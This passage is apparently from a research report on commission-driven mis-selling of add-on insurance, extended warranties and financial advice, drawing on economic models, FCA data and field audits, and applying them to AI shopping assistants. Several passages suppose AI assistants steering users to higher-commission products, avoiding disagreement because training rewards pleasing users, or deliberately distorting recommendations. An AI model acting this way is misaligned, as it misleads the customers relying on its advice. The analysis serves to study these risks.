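|---|---|---|
| Adviser says buy | Good advice | Wasted money, which the customer may never notice |
| Adviser says don't buy | A mistake that is obvious if the loss occurs | Good advice |

Adviser and customer therefore learn much more from under-recommendation than from over-recommendation. The same imbalance might affect how people rate an AI system's answers.

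Dulleck and Kerschbamer show that self-interested experts can be honest. If customers can verify which treatment they received, experts do best to set prices that give them the same profit on each one. Suppose the treatments cost £2 and £6 to supply, and the expert charges £3 and £7. The expert makes £1 either way, so has no reason to misdiagnose. Customers can infer the expert's incentives from the prices, so they avoid experts who profit more from one treatment than another. The result also requires customers to be alike, and to be committed to treatment once diagnosed.

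They mention insurance brokers as an example, because brokers' mark-ups tend to be similar across products. Similar mark-ups aren't enough for unneeded cover, because the right treatment may be no policy, and a broker paid by commission earns nothing for recommending that. Equal profit would mean earning as much for saying "you don't need this" as for making a sale, as an adviser who charges a flat consultation fee does.

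In the credence-goods model, sellers are liable for providing too little treatment but not for providing too much. Similarly, a firm that feared blame only for uninsured losses would have reason to make its assistant recommend cover to almost everyone.

### An assistant whose operator earns commission

The add-on models predict that such an operator will gain from customers' inattention and have little reason to correct it. The credence-goods model predicts that the operator will recommend unneeded cover whenever it earns more by advising customers to buy than by advising them not to.

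Applied to AI assistants, Inderst and Ottaviani's model suggests that penalties could work better than they do on sales staff, provided that somebody detects the bad sales. They point out that a firm able to verify that its agent had reached a customer could pay for the effort directly, without biasing the advice. An AI assistant does not need to be paid to look for customers, and its operator can read every conversation, so the costs that made honesty expensive in the table would mostly disappear. The operator would then sell whenever the price exceeded its costs plus the expected penalty, much like a sole trader.

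However, training could bring the conflict back. If the operator scores an assistant by its sales, a conversation that ends without a sale gets a low score whether the assistant was unhelpful or honest. *Misselling (financial) products*, a related theoretical paper, finds that a firm that can pay its agents only through commission cannot enforce a sales standard above a certain level. Training on sales alone looks similar. The operator might not notice the conflict. *TourMart* (2026) argues that, for AI travel agents, an ordinary sales test cannot distinguish a message that finds the user a better match from one that steers them to a worse product with a higher commission.

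The operator's objective may also affect how many questions the assistant asks. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) describes recent theory in which a platform that wants to maximise completed sales may do best to learn little about customers' preferences. A platform that earns commission may want to learn more, because this raises market prices. If the same logic applied to eligibility, an assistant trained to complete sales would have little reason to ask whether a borrower was self-employed.

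The size of the commission may influence an AI assistant less than it would a salesperson. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports a test of flight recommendations on an old model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Raising the booking site's commission from 1% to 20% changed how often the model recommended the sponsored flight by at most seven percentage points, while raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 changed it by about 80 points. However, the operator still cares about the commission and writes the assistant's instructions.

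All this leaves open why customers would listen to a biased adviser. *How Far Can an Agent Push?* (2026) gives a formula for how much bias a rational buyer will put up with. Suppose a share p of customers need a product, which costs c and is worth v to them and nothing to anyone else. An adviser who recommends it to all of them can also recommend it to a fraction

p/(1 − p) × (v/c − 1)

of the others before buyers would do better to stop listening. If 30% of customers need the cover and it is worth twice its price to them, that fraction is 43%. Half of the people who buy would then not need it. Buyers who learned from bad purchases would lose trust sooner, but with insurance they seldom get the chance.

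Actual buyers may be even more trusting. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) asked people to choose between two funds that tracked the same index. Each fund charged a fixed fee β on every purchase and a share α of the final value. An investor who put in x each period ended up with (x − β)(1 − α) multiplied by the same market returns, so one fund was better whatever the market did. (Insurance policies are rarely this easy to compare, because their value depends on the buyer's aversion to risk.) A chatbot told to promote the worse fund cut the share of people choosing the better one by 29.3 percentage points. It was about as persuasive when participants knew that a bank would profit. This is evidence against models in which buyers discount advice from interested parties, and against the prediction that disclosure will make firms behave.

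### An assistant that compares the whole market

A comparison assistant counters the point-of-sale advantage by finding the £30 warranty that the shop does not mention. Sellers may respond by making their profits on charges that are harder to compare. Sara Fisher Ellison's *Add-ons as an Obfuscation Strategy on the Internet* describes an online market where a search engine had made prices easy to compare, and retailers used add-ons to escape the competition. An assistant would need to compare total costs, including the extras that each seller adds at the checkout.

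It may also favour some sellers without anyone intending it. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) treats a marketing cue as equivalent to a price cut, because both make an AI shopper more likely to choose the product. It also finds that some models favour whichever option comes first. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) simulates a platform and its sellers, which each learn by trial and error to exploit the AI shoppers' biases without any agreement between them. In the simulation, the effect disappears only when the biases do.

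If a comparison service earns its income from commission, insurers can compete for its recommendation instead of for the customer. *Competition through Commissions and Kickbacks* (Inderst and Ottaviani, 2012) models this competition and finds that compulsory disclosure and caps on commission can have unintended effects on welfare. *The Evolution of Trust under Institutional Moral Hazard* (2025) finds that a platform earning commission from both good and bad sellers gains when buyers cannot tell them apart, as long as the buyers keep buying. This incentive is somewhat limited, because a platform that wants to charge higher commission needs more accurate ratings to keep good sellers in business.

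Even a neutral comparison of warranties may not help a buyer who would be better off without one. If cover is worth £15 to the buyer and every warranty costs between £30 and £80, ranking them does not help unless "none" is one of the options.

### An assistant that earns nothing

The add-on models give the most reason for hope when an assistant doesn't need the sale. Transparent had no reason to warn Hilton's guests about the extras, because the warning brought it no business. An assistant that doesn't need that business can tell everyone to avoid them.

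An assistant with enough users might influence prices. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) discusses a model by Ichihashi and Smolin in which an AI system deliberately distorts its recommendations to push down a monopolist's price. An insurance assistant might similarly under-recommend cover, advising some people against policies that would benefit them in order to force the insurer to charge everyone less, though the people left uninsured might object.

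Good advice from one source can also make people too trusting of others. *Doing Less for More* (2025) models expert services and shows that a higher proportion of honest experts can leave consumers worse off, because consumers then accept recommendations more readily and opportunistic experts take advantage. If chatbots that aren't paid to sell taught people to trust AI advice, a bank could more easily sell unneeded cover through its own AI assistant.

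Without commission, Inderst and Ottaviani's model contains no incentive to mis-sell, and the adviser in the credence-goods model is indifferent between saying "buy" and "don't buy". An indifferent adviser is not necessarily honest, but Dulleck and Kerschbamer assume that an expert with nothing to gain gives the right treatment, and note that a slight feeling of guilt would have the same effect. That assumption is reasonable for a mechanic but may not hold for an AI system, because training may have biased it towards one of the answers.

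Erlei (2025) tested the assumption in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, played the expert in a credence-goods game with human customers and was instructed to care only about its own earnings. In one version, it set prices of 4 and 8 for treatments that cost it 2 and 6, so it earned the same from each. It still chose the cheaper treatment every time, even for customers whose problem it could not solve.

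## Experiments and sales data on buyers of add-on insurance and extended warranties

Removing the seller's commission would do little good if buyers wanted poor-value cover anyway. They might want it because they overestimate the risk, strongly dislike risk, or like the peace of mind. Or they might not want it much, but buy it because a seller brings it up at the right moment. An AI assistant that states the true failure rate can help buyers who have misjudged it, but not those who know the odds and buy anyway.

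### An experiment with late offers

The FCA chose add-on insurance for its first study of competition in a market, partly because of PPI. The study included an online shopping experiment with 1,514 members of a UK survey panel, which Iscenko, Duke and colleagues (2014) describe in *How does selling insurance as an add-on affect consumer decisions?*

Each participant shopped for five products: a boiler, a tablet, a laptop, a holiday and car hire. Each product carried a risk that participants could insure against, such as a boiler breakdown that affected 4 buyers in 100. The researchers told them in advance how likely the loss was and how much it would cost. Up to eleven shops sold each product. Quality was the same at every shop, but insurance prices ranged from 0.9 to 5 times the expected payout. Visiting another shop meant waiting five seconds at first, and longer with each further search.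 Participants who shopped well earned more real money, but the most anyone made was just under £5.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five ways of selling the insurance. The prices below are in pounds used only within the experiment, and the expected payout averaged about £41.

| How the shop offered the insurance | Buyers who took the first insurance offer they saw | Average price paid | Participants who missed the cheapest deal available to them |
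|---|---|---|---|
| On its own | 16% | £72 | 4% |
| With the product, both prices visible from the start | 17% | £89 | 17% |
| Only after the shopper chose the product | 65% | £102 | 24% |
| After that choice, with rival insurers' offers alongside | 7% | £65 | 20% |
| After that choice, with rival offers one click away | 14% | £71 | 20% |

The second and third rows differ only in when shoppers saw the insurance. Checking the insurance price at a shop they had already visited took two clicks and no waiting, yet most people did not check. Half of the mistakes in the late-offer group came from picking the cheapest main product instead of the cheapest combination. Late offers also made people less sensitive to price. Shoppers in that group accepted 23% of the offers priced at more than 4.5 times the expected payout, compared with 5% when both prices were visible from the start.

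The late offer made people overpay for insurance, which is a different problem from buying insurance they didn't need. It did not make more people buy. Of those who got the late offer, 69% bought insurance, compared with 74% of those who saw the price from the start.

Rival offers brought the price down, partly because shoppers had twice as many offers to choose from. They also raised the share of people who bought insurance to 85%. Iscenko and colleagues suggest that the option to search drew people's attention to the insurance. An AI assistant that lists five cheaper warranties might therefore lead more people to buy one, including people who would be better off without it.

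Ordinary risk aversion is a poor explanation for these purchases. Participants knew the odds and could lose only a few pounds of real money, so under the usual theory even a cautious person should have paid barely more than the expected payout. Peace of mind also seems unlikely to explain much, since the boiler was imaginary. Perhaps participants acted as they would in real shops, or treated the pounds on the screen as real. The researchers did not count buying insurance as a mistake, since some people may be very averse to risk, and they warned that take-up in real markets could differ. The differences in take-up between groups are more reliable than the levels of take-up.

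Monthly pricing had a smaller effect. Participants who saw the annual premium as a monthly figure looked at 16% fewer offers and paid £81 on average instead of £76, but were no more likely to buy.

### What real buyers got for their money

For the main report, the FCA's *General insurance add-ons* (2014), the regulator also collected data from firms and surveyed recent customers. It covered five kinds of insurance but could not get reliable claims ratios for gadget cover. The other four were:

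| Product | Claims ratio as an add-on | Claims ratio when bought separately | Paid claims a year per 1,000 add-on policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 52% | 42% | 30 |
| Home emergency | 25% | 28% | 50 |
| Guaranteed asset protection (GAP), for cars | 10% | no data | 3 |
| Personal accident | under 9% | 15% | 0.5 |

On a similar measure, home insurance paid out 53% of premiums in 2012 and motor insurance 80%.

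Selling cover as an add-on does not always make it poor value. Travel insurance returned more as an add-on than when bought separately, and personal accident insurance was poor value either way. The FCA was less worried about travel insurance because people buy it often and know roughly what it does. They rarely get the chance to learn what personal accident cover does. Most firms selling it as an add-on paid about one claim a year for every 20,000 to 25,000 policies.

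Add-ons are cheap to sell, so high selling costs do not explain the low ratios. According to the FCA's *Methodology and analysis of firm data* (2014), one firm spent £7 on an add-on policy and £24 on a comparable stand-alone one. Most firms that sold home emergency cover as an add-on and supplied profit figures kept more than 70% of their income from it as pre-tax profit. One seller of personal accident insurance, with a margin of about 80%, noted internally that another price rise risked looking like "profiteering", then raised its prices.

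The customer survey fits the experiment well. Among add-on buyers, 58% had considered no other policy, compared with 22% of people who bought separately. And 38% of add-on buyers had not thought about insurance before the day they bought it, compared with 15% of those who bought separately. Three or four months later, 19% of add-on buyers did not know they had the policy. But people who bought separately understood their cover only slightly better, answering 48% of simple questions about it correctly, compared with 46% for add-on buyers.

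In the survey, 92% of customers said they had felt no pressure, and another 6% only a little. Sellers may still have influenced them, because 58% of add-on buyers said they had trusted the salesperson's view that they should buy the product, twice the share among people who bought the product separately. The FCA also cited an earlier experiment for the FSA in which professional salespeople sold insurance to participants. The seller's skill affected purchases more than any of the changes to disclosure did.

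Defaults can increase insurance sales without any persuasion. One large insurer offered legal expenses cover under two brands. About 80% of customers took the cover at the brand that pre-selected it, compared with about 40% at the brand where they had to select it themselves. The two brands may have attracted different customers, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large gap. AI purchasing agents could create a similar problem by accepting a pre-ticked box on behalf of every user.

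### Delaying, then suspending, GAP sales

If a car is stolen or destroyed in a crash, ordinary motor insurance usually pays what the car was worth at the time. GAP insurance covers the difference between that sum and either the original price or the amount still owed on finance. Car dealers sold it for about £300 on average. Of the people who bought it as an add-on, 59% had not thought about insurance before that day.

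The FCA tried to separate the two decisions. From September 2015, a dealer who brought up GAP insurance had to give the customer written information, including the fact that other firms sold it, and then wait two clear days before completing the sale. (A customer who was keen could contact the dealer and complete it the next day.)

*An evaluation of our guaranteed asset protection insurance intervention* (Brauner, Charles and colleagues, 2018) used sales records and a consumer survey to estimate the rule's effect. Add-on sales were an estimated 16% to 23% lower than they would have been without the rule, and the share of customers who shopped around more than doubled. The National Franchised Dealers Association, a trade body for car dealers whose members were among the sellers, reported that total GAP sales fell by only 4%, to just over a million a year. However, the car finance market was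 growing at the time, which would have pushed sales up without the rule.

The customers who dropped out mostly went without GAP insurance. Stand-alone sellers increased their share of sales from 6% to 8%, although the FCA had expected it to reach as much as 40%. Prices also fell much less than the 17% the FCA had thought possible. Brauner and colleagues concluded that when customers first hear of a product from the seller, weakening the point-of-sale advantage tends to reduce purchases more than it helps rival sellers.

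Some customers changed their minds when given two days to think, which suggests that they had not wanted the cover very much, but most customers still bought it. It is also impossible to tell from the fall in sales how many people sensibly decided against GAP insurance and how many needed it but never got round to going back.

The delay did not make the policies better value. According to the FCA's *Information on GAP Insurance* (2024), customers paid £308 million in premiums in 2022 and got back about 6% of it in claims, a smaller share than in the years before the rule. Claims were 4.4% of premiums for add-on policies and 6.9% for stand-alone ones. Firms classed three quarters of the premiums as stand-alone, which is hard to reconcile with stand-alone policies' 8% share of sales a few years earlier. They may have defined the categories differently, so the overall figure is more reliable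 than the separate figures for each type.

In February 2024, insurers with 80% of the market agreed to stop selling GAP insurance at the FCA's request. Some had been paying 70% of the premium in commission. That May, the FCA let four insurers resume sales with much lower commission. It estimated that the changes would save customers about £70 million a year, assuming the claims ratio rose to around 30%.

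The FCA's *General insurance value measures data 2025* gives a claims ratio for stand-alone GAP insurance of 7% in 2022, 22% in 2023, 104% in 2024 and 53% in 2025. Much of the rise probably comes from the suspension. GAP policies last about three years, so insurers went on paying claims on old policies while taking in few new premiums. If an insurer pays £7 million in claims each year and its premiums fall from £100 million to £10 million, its claims ratio rises from 7% to 70% without any customer getting a better deal. The FCA says the figures may not yet represent the product's value. Its *Simplifying the insurance rules* (2026) left the GAP rules unchanged until more data was available.

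### Why people buy extended warranties

Abito and Salant (2019), in *The Effect of Product Misperception on Economic Outcomes*, compared three reasons why extended warranties sell so well at high prices: sellers' market power, ordinary risk aversion, and mistaken beliefs about how often products fail. They used purchase records to estimate a model with all three, which let them remove one at a time to see how the market would change.

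Mistaken beliefs about failure rates mattered most. In a 2017 draft, Abito and Salant estimated that correcting them would cut both the number of warranties sold and the profits on them by more than 80%. In their experiment, telling people the failure rate significantly reduced what they would pay for a warranty. The experiment is important because the beliefs in this kind of model are inferred from purchases, and purchase records alone may not distinguish somebody who pays too much for peace of mind from somebody who overestimates the risk.

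Better information also helped buyers more than extra competition did. *Discussion of Abito and Salant*, by the economist Ginger Jin, also lists the finding that reducing sellers' market power without correcting buyers' beliefs makes welfare worse. This could happen with the £80 warranty from the section on economic models, which was worth about £15. A customer who thinks the chance of the £150 repair is 30% instead of 10% values the warranty at about £45 and refuses to pay £80. If competition cuts the price to £40, this customer buys it and loses £25 on average. Customers who would have bought at £80 each save £40, so the overall effect depends on how many buyers there are of each kind.

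*How Do People Value Extended Warranties?* (Huysentruyt and Read, 2008) reports two field surveys of consumers. They greatly overestimated the chance of a breakdown and the cost of repairing it, but these errors did not fully explain why they bought warranties. Their decisions depended on how bad a breakdown would be, not on how likely they thought it was, a pattern called probability neglect. The best predictor of buying was the emotional benefit people expected from having the warranty.

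This makes it less certain that stating failure rates would help. People who ignore probabilities should not care whether the stated rate is right. Yet participants in Abito and Salant's experiment did respond to it, perhaps because shoppers rarely think about failure rates until somebody mentions one. The FCA's participants, however, could see the odds and still paid well above the expected payout, even when they bought the insurance on its own. Stating the failure rate will probably reduce overpayment without ending it. Asking people about their feelings also has a weakness, since those who have decided to buy a warranty may cite peace of mind because it is an easy reason to give.

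In 2009 the marketing researchers Tao Chen, Ajay Kalra and Baohong Sun published an analysis of household purchases at an electronics retailer. Households bought warranties more often for products that people own for pleasure than for practical ones, and more often when they had received an unexpected discount on the product. A discount does not make a television more likely to break, so the second result suggests that mood or spare cash affects the decision. Lower-income households were also more likely to buy warranties. That could be sensible, because they would find an unexpected repair bill harder to pay. But even the buyer with only £300 in the earlier example should have refused the £80 warranty.

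### Overpaying without a sales pitch

Sellers' tactics may not be the whole explanation, since people also seem to choose poorly when nobody is offering them an extra at the till. Home insurance offers partial evidence, because customers choose a deductible, the part of each claim they pay themselves. In a 2010 study of 50,000 American home insurance policies by the economist Justin Sydnor, customers who chose a $500 deductible when they could have had $1,000 paid about $100 a year more for it. Fewer than 5% of them claimed in a year, so the extra cover was worth less than $25 a year on average.

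A customer who chose the higher deductible would save $500 in five years, enough to cover the extra cost of one claim, and would expect to make less than one claim in twenty years. For risk aversion to explain choosing the lower deductible, a household with $100,000 would need relative risk aversion in the hundreds, far outside the usual range.

Insurance agents may have steered some of these customers, so the study does not entirely exclude the influence of salespeople. But the customers had set out to buy home insurance and were not offered it during another purchase. People seem to have some desire to insure against modest losses even when the seller has no point-of-sale advantage. The people who rate AI systems' answers presumably share that desire.

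### Whether peace of mind justifies the price

The best defence of these products is that they may reduce worry even for people who never claim. A claims ratio doesn't measure this benefit, but economists have no good grounds to dismiss it, and the FCA accepted that it can make insurance valuable. In the FCA's survey, 52% of add-on buyers and 65% of people who bought separately said their main reason for buying was to avoid regret, the most common answer in both groups. In each group, 86% said they would buy the policy again.

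However, nearly a fifth of the add-on buyers had forgotten that they owned the policy, so it could not reassure them. Others feel reassured about cover they do not have. One participant in the FCA's research believed that a travel policy covered £750 of ski equipment, then read the document and found that it would pay only half the value of a £500 set. Most of the satisfied customers had bought their policies a few months earlier and had not yet tried to claim. A PPI customer whose job or health ruled out a claim could have been just as satisfied.

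Sellers can also create the worry they then offer to relieve. Even when the worry is real, a seller can charge too much for relieving it. Participants in the FCA's experiment paid £13 more for the same protection because they saw the price later, and the delay cannot plausibly have given them £13 worth of extra reassurance.

The defence therefore works best for buyers who know what they are paying for. Of the £80 warranty price, about £15 covers the risk of a repair and the other £65 buys peace of mind. Some people will think that is worth it, and an AI assistant that has plainly told them about this split has no reason to talk them out of it.

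### What an assistant could change

An assistant could correct several of these mistakes before the customer pays. It could state the failure rate and the usual repair cost, turn a monthly price into a total, and ask whether another policy already covers the loss. In the FCA's survey, 64% of add-on buyers had not considered whether they were already covered. The assistant could also look up rival offers. In the experiment, putting those offers one click away doubled the share of buyers who took the first offer they saw, from 7% to 14%. An assistant that compares prices unprompted should therefore help more than one that waits to be asked.

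The timing of an assistant's advice also matters. An assistant that a customer consults before going to the car dealer can have the same effect as the two-day delay without making the customer wait. If a retailer's assistant mentions the protection plan only at the checkout, the customer faces the conditions shown in the third row of the table.

All of this depends on the assistant having an accurate failure rate and using it. Sales copy for warranties seldom emphasises how rarely products break, and an assistant that has learned from such copy, or finds it in a web search, may not emphasise it either. If asked about the £80 warranty, the assistant could reply that about one appliance in ten needs a £150 repair, so the cover is worth roughly £15. It could also reply that repairs can cost £150 and that many people value the peace of mind. Both answers are true, but the second leaves out the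 probability of a repair, which Huysentruyt and Read's buyers were already ignoring.

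## Field studies of human advisers

A human adviser might leave out a product's failure rate to protect a commission, or because they sincerely think warranties are good value. Banning commission wouldn't prevent honest mistakes, so it matters how much bad advice those mistakes cause.

### Shopping for life insurance in India

For *Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents* (2013), Anagol, Cole and Sarkar sent trained shoppers to find out how life insurance agents on commission advised people in two large Indian cities. Each agent sold for a single insurer. Customers mostly chose between term insurance, which pays out only if they die within a set period, and whole life insurance, which combines cover with savings and pays the agent much more.

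Whole life insurance was a much worse deal than term insurance. In one example, a 35-year-old man wants 500,000 rupees of cover (about $10,000) for 25 years. A savings-linked policy from the state-owned insurer cost 25,186 rupees a year for 16 years and, on the insurer's assumptions, paid 878,000 rupees at the end. Term insurance for the same amount cost 2,767 rupees a year. If he bought the term insurance and put the difference into government savings certificates at 8%, he would finish with about 1.32 million rupees, and his family would get more if he died at any point before then.

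The shoppers memorised scripts that matched their real family circumstances, and the researchers did not tell them what the study was testing. In the first two dozen trial visits, every agent recommended a savings-linked policy. The researchers then made the script blunter, so that shoppers said they wanted cover against risk and preferred to save at a bank. Only 9% of the next 60 visits ended with a recommendation to buy term insurance alone.

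The main experiment consisted of 557 visits. Half the scripts described a need for affordable cover, which term insurance would meet. The others described someone who wanted to save but lacked the discipline to do it alone, for whom whole life insurance might be reasonable. Each shopper also said they had heard that one of the two products was good. The researchers chose that product at random, so it often didn't match the need in the script.

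Of the agents who met a shopper needing term insurance, 5% recommended only term and 74% recommended only whole life. One agent asked, "Are you planning on killing yourself?" The table shows how often agents recommended any term insurance, calculated from each group's results.

| What the shopper needed | Had heard term was good | Had heard whole life was good |
|---|---|---|
| Term insurance | 25% | 14% |
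| Whole life insurance | 12% | 2% |

What shoppers had heard influenced the agents about as much as what they needed. This was so even for shoppers who needed help with saving but had heard good things about term insurance. An agent interested only in the largest commission should have put them right, because whole life paid more. Anagol and colleagues suggest that contradicting a customer puts the sale at risk. (Agents might instead have taken the remark as a clue to what the customer needed, but then they should have given it less weight when it conflicted with a plainly stated need, and they didn't.)

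So commission can lead to bad advice by giving agents a reason to recommend expensive products and by making them reluctant to disagree with customers. An assistant that earns no commission lacks that reason to recommend expensive products, but it could still avoid disagreeing with users if its training rewarded pleasing them.

The bad advice also left families with too little cover. Among shoppers who needed term insurance and had heard it was good, agents who recommended term suggested an average of 2.3 million rupees of cover for about 31,000 rupees a year. Those who recommended whole life suggested 522,000 rupees of cover for about 28,000 a year. The audit team reported that agents usually began by working out what the customer could afford each month. An evaluation of AI advice that counted only whether people bought insurance would miss this harm.

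### Competition, knowledge and a disclosure rule

Some shoppers said their information came from another agent they were thinking of buying from, and others said it came from a friend. The source made little difference overall. But when shoppers needed term insurance and had heard that whole life was good, mentioning the rival agent raised the share of recommendations that included term insurance from 9% to 19%. Agents mostly recommended term insurance alongside whole life rather than instead of it, so a shopper who followed the advice would still have bought something unsuitable.

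Shoppers who showed some knowledge of insurance did slightly better too. In a separate set of 217 visits, agents recommended term insurance to 27% of these shoppers, compared with 18% of those who admitted knowing little. The difference is only weakly significant, and again the agents seldom recommended term insurance alone.

A rule change then provided a test of disclosure. From 1 July 2010, Indian agents had to disclose their commission on unit-linked policies, which combine life cover with investment in shares. They already had to disclose the total charges, so the new information was how much of those charges went to the agent. Shoppers asked about these policies in 257 visits before and after the change.

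The share of agents recommending a unit-linked policy fell from 83% to 56%, while the share recommending whole life, on which they still did not have to disclose their commission, rose from 15% to 43%. Term insurance stayed at 1%. More of the later visits were to agents of the state-owned insurer, who recommended fewer unit-linked policies anyway, but Anagol and colleagues still found a fall of 19 percentage points after adjusting for this and other differences.

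The fall in recommendations of unit-linked policies after 1 July is the study's best evidence that agents were protecting their income. The only thing about the policies that changed that day was what agents had to disclose about their pay. An agent who thought the policies were best for the customer should have kept recommending them.

However, the study had no comparison group of agents who earned no commission, and some agents may not have known that whole life was a bad deal. The official study guide for new agents described it as a unique product that nothing else could replicate. In the version published in 2017, Anagol and colleagues added a survey of agents, which suggested that limited product knowledge contributed to bad advice, as did commission. Ignorance may still be common. In a survey by the Indian brokerage Upstox, reported in *The missing link in insurance* (2026), 57% of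 agents said they did not fully understand the internal rate of return, the figure a customer needs to compare a savings policy with a bank deposit. Upstox has a commercial interest in the subject, so its survey deserves some caution.

### American advisers and clients who already had good portfolios

Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012), in *The Market for Financial Advice*, used trained shoppers to test American financial advisers. Some shoppers presented a portfolio built on a mistake that advisers could profit from, such as buying funds because they had recently done well. Others presented a portfolio that gave advisers less to gain, such as a diversified set of index funds, which track the whole market for a very low fee.

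Advisers failed to correct their clients' mistakes, and often reinforced the ones that were profitable for the advisers. They also encouraged clients who already had a cheap, diversified portfolio to switch to actively managed funds, which charge more because a manager picks the investments. The Indian agents, by contrast, had gone along with some customers who were right.

The pattern fits self-interest well, but an adviser who sincerely believed in active management would have given the index-fund client the same advice. Shoppers can record what advisers recommend to other people, but seeing how advisers invest their own money helps show what they believe.

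### Canadian advisers who followed their own advice

*The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2021) uses records from two large Canadian firms. According to CXO Advisory's *Ask for Advisor's Personal Investing Performance?*, the records cover 3,276 advisers and 488,263 clients between 1999 and 2013.

The advisers mostly invested their own money the way they told their clients to. They traded often, chased recent returns, held too few investments and preferred expensive, actively managed funds. After fees, their returns fell about 3% a year short of a market benchmark, and their clients' returns were similar. Before fees, advisers trailed the benchmark by 0.68% a year while clients beat it by 0.14%, so most of the shortfall came from fees. Advisers who knew their advice was poor would have had good reason to buy cheap index funds for themselves.

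Sincere belief is by far the most likely reason most advisers held bad investments themselves. Linnainmaa and colleagues found that former advisers kept investing in the same way after leaving the industry. If they had held those investments only to reassure clients, they should have sold them when they left.

The research does not completely rule out harm from commission. *Costly Financial Advice* (2015), an earlier version of it, reported that advisers sometimes made trades that served only their own interests. But differences in advisers' beliefs explained most of the variation in how much they earned from clients.

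Commission may also influence what advisers sincerely believe. A firm that profits from active funds has reason to hire people who believe in them and to train others to believe the same, so it doesn't need anyone to lie. The Indian study guide could have worked similarly, by teaching new agents a mistake that happened to suit the insurers. A ban on commission would remove the firms' reason to teach such beliefs, but people who already held them might go on giving the same advice for years.

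### Changing the commission

The most direct test is to change what advisers earn and see whether their clients choose differently. Chile's pension reforms came close to this. Retirees there can buy an annuity, which pays an income for life, or keep their savings invested and make programmed withdrawals. At first, intermediaries earned commission only on annuities. The regulator later cut that commission and, in a separate reform, let independent advisers earn commission on withdrawals too. After each change, a smaller share of those advisers' clients chose annuities.

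The Chilean advisers therefore seem to have responded to pay in a way that honest error alone cannot explain. But an annuity suits some retirees very well, so a fall in sales does not by itself mean that the advice improved. Commission also never fell to zero, so we cannot tell from the reforms how much bias would have remained without it.

### When advisers admit a conflict of interest

Loewenstein, Cain and Sah point out in *The Limits of Transparency* that nearly all policies on conflicts of interest rely on disclosure. Disclosure is cheap and leaves the decision to the customer, but it can also make the advice worse.

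In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked participants to guess how much money was in a jar of coins. The guessers saw the jar briefly and from a distance, and earned more for accurate guesses. Each received a suggestion from an adviser, another participant who had examined the jar closely. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate, and others when it was high.

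Advisers rewarded for accuracy suggested about $16.50 on average. Those rewarded for high guesses suggested about $20 when guessers did not know about the incentive and about $24 when they did. Guessers who knew discounted the advice more, but by less than the extra $4, so they ended up worse off than those who did not know.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore suggested that advisers may have exaggerated because they expected guessers to discount the advice, or because they felt that a warning made it fair to exaggerate. They found support for both explanations in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011). They also found that showing buyers biased and unbiased advice side by side remedied their failure to discount enough. A borrower could now make this comparison by checking a bank's recommendation with an independent chatbot, provided that the chatbot did not share the bank's bias.

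Disclosing an adviser's financial interest can also put pressure on the buyer to follow the advice. Across six experiments in *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people trusted the advice less after a disclosure but could feel more obliged to follow it, because refusing would deny the adviser the money. The pressure was weaker when they could decide in private. Chatbot users can usually decide in private, and few would worry about the chatbot's income, so they would probably feel less of this pressure.

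In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran a coin-jar experiment in which advisers had to compete for clients and protect their reputations. They concluded that compulsory disclosure may be unnecessary under those conditions. Reputation is a weaker check on insurance advice because customers can rarely judge that advice.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed. Deck and Tracy describe research on laws that make drug companies' payments to doctors public. A Massachusetts law reduced prescriptions of several kinds of drugs, both branded and generic. A 2012 federal law hardly changed average payments, and companies responded by paying more to fewer doctors.

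In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) suggest why the laboratory results disagree. Disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. Doctors, by contrast, are often biased without intending to be, and patients have trouble believing that a well-meaning doctor could mislead them. The Canadian advisers would pose the same problem. If a client had asked whether they believed in the funds they recommended, they would have honestly said yes.

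### What each cause of bad advice predicts

| | If the adviser's pay causes the bias | If sincere error causes the bias |
|---|---|---|
| Does removing the commission cure it? | Mostly, once nobody gains from the sale | No |
| Does disclosing the commission help? | Sometimes, if buyers discount the advice enough | Very little, and an adviser without commission has nothing to disclose |
| Which customers get the same bad advice? | Those whose advisers are paid in the same way, especially customers who seem easy to persuade | Everyone who consults an adviser with that belief |

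The Indian results fit the pay column fairly well, because agents changed their recommendations when they had to reveal their commission and gave somewhat better advice to knowledgeable customers. The Canadian results fit the error column. An adviser's own portfolio influenced clients' portfolios more than the clients' own characteristics did, according to the introduction to an interview with Linnainmaa on the investment podcast Rational Reminder. Two clients with quite different needs could end up with similar investments because they shared an adviser.

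This result is more worrying for AI assistants. A mistaken belief held by one Canadian adviser in the sample reached about 150 clients on average. A widely used chatbot could pass one on to millions, and a "sponsored" label would not correct it.

### Where the comparison with software breaks down

The Canadian advisers were sincere in a clear sense, because they risked their own savings. An AI assistant has no savings and never needs insurance, so researchers can't test it the same way. Calling an assistant's error sincere can only mean that the error persists when neither the assistant's instructions nor its training rewards a sale. This doesn't settle whether the model in some sense believes its answer, but the customer's loss is the same either way.

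Some of the psychology may not apply to AI assistants either. Advisers may feel entitled to exaggerate after a disclosure because it eases their conscience, and we can't safely assume that a language model has anything similar. A model could still learn to exaggerate after a disclosure if doing so led to more sales in training.

Some assistants do have a financial interest. Reuter and Schoar (2024), in *Demand-Side and Supply-Side Constraints in the Market for Financial Advice*, warn that technology can make advice cheap but also build conflicts of interest into opaque algorithms. A bank's assistant could mis-sell both because it learned a mistake from sales copy and because it was instructed to sell.

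The studies also examined sales unlike those of PPI. The Canadian and American research concerned investments, and the Indian shoppers had sought out life insurance rather than being offered it during another purchase. The studies can show that advisers make costly mistakes without meaning to, but not that AI systems make the same mistakes about add-on cover.

Errors in software should at least be easier to correct. Canadian advisers kept their expensive investing habits even after they had left the job, whereas a developer can retrain a model, though only after learning of the error. The FSA could examine banks' sales scripts and bonus schemes for signs of mis-selling, but an assistant that recommends too much insurance by mistake may have no script or bonus scheme to examine.

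## Experiments on what training teaches assistants to recommend

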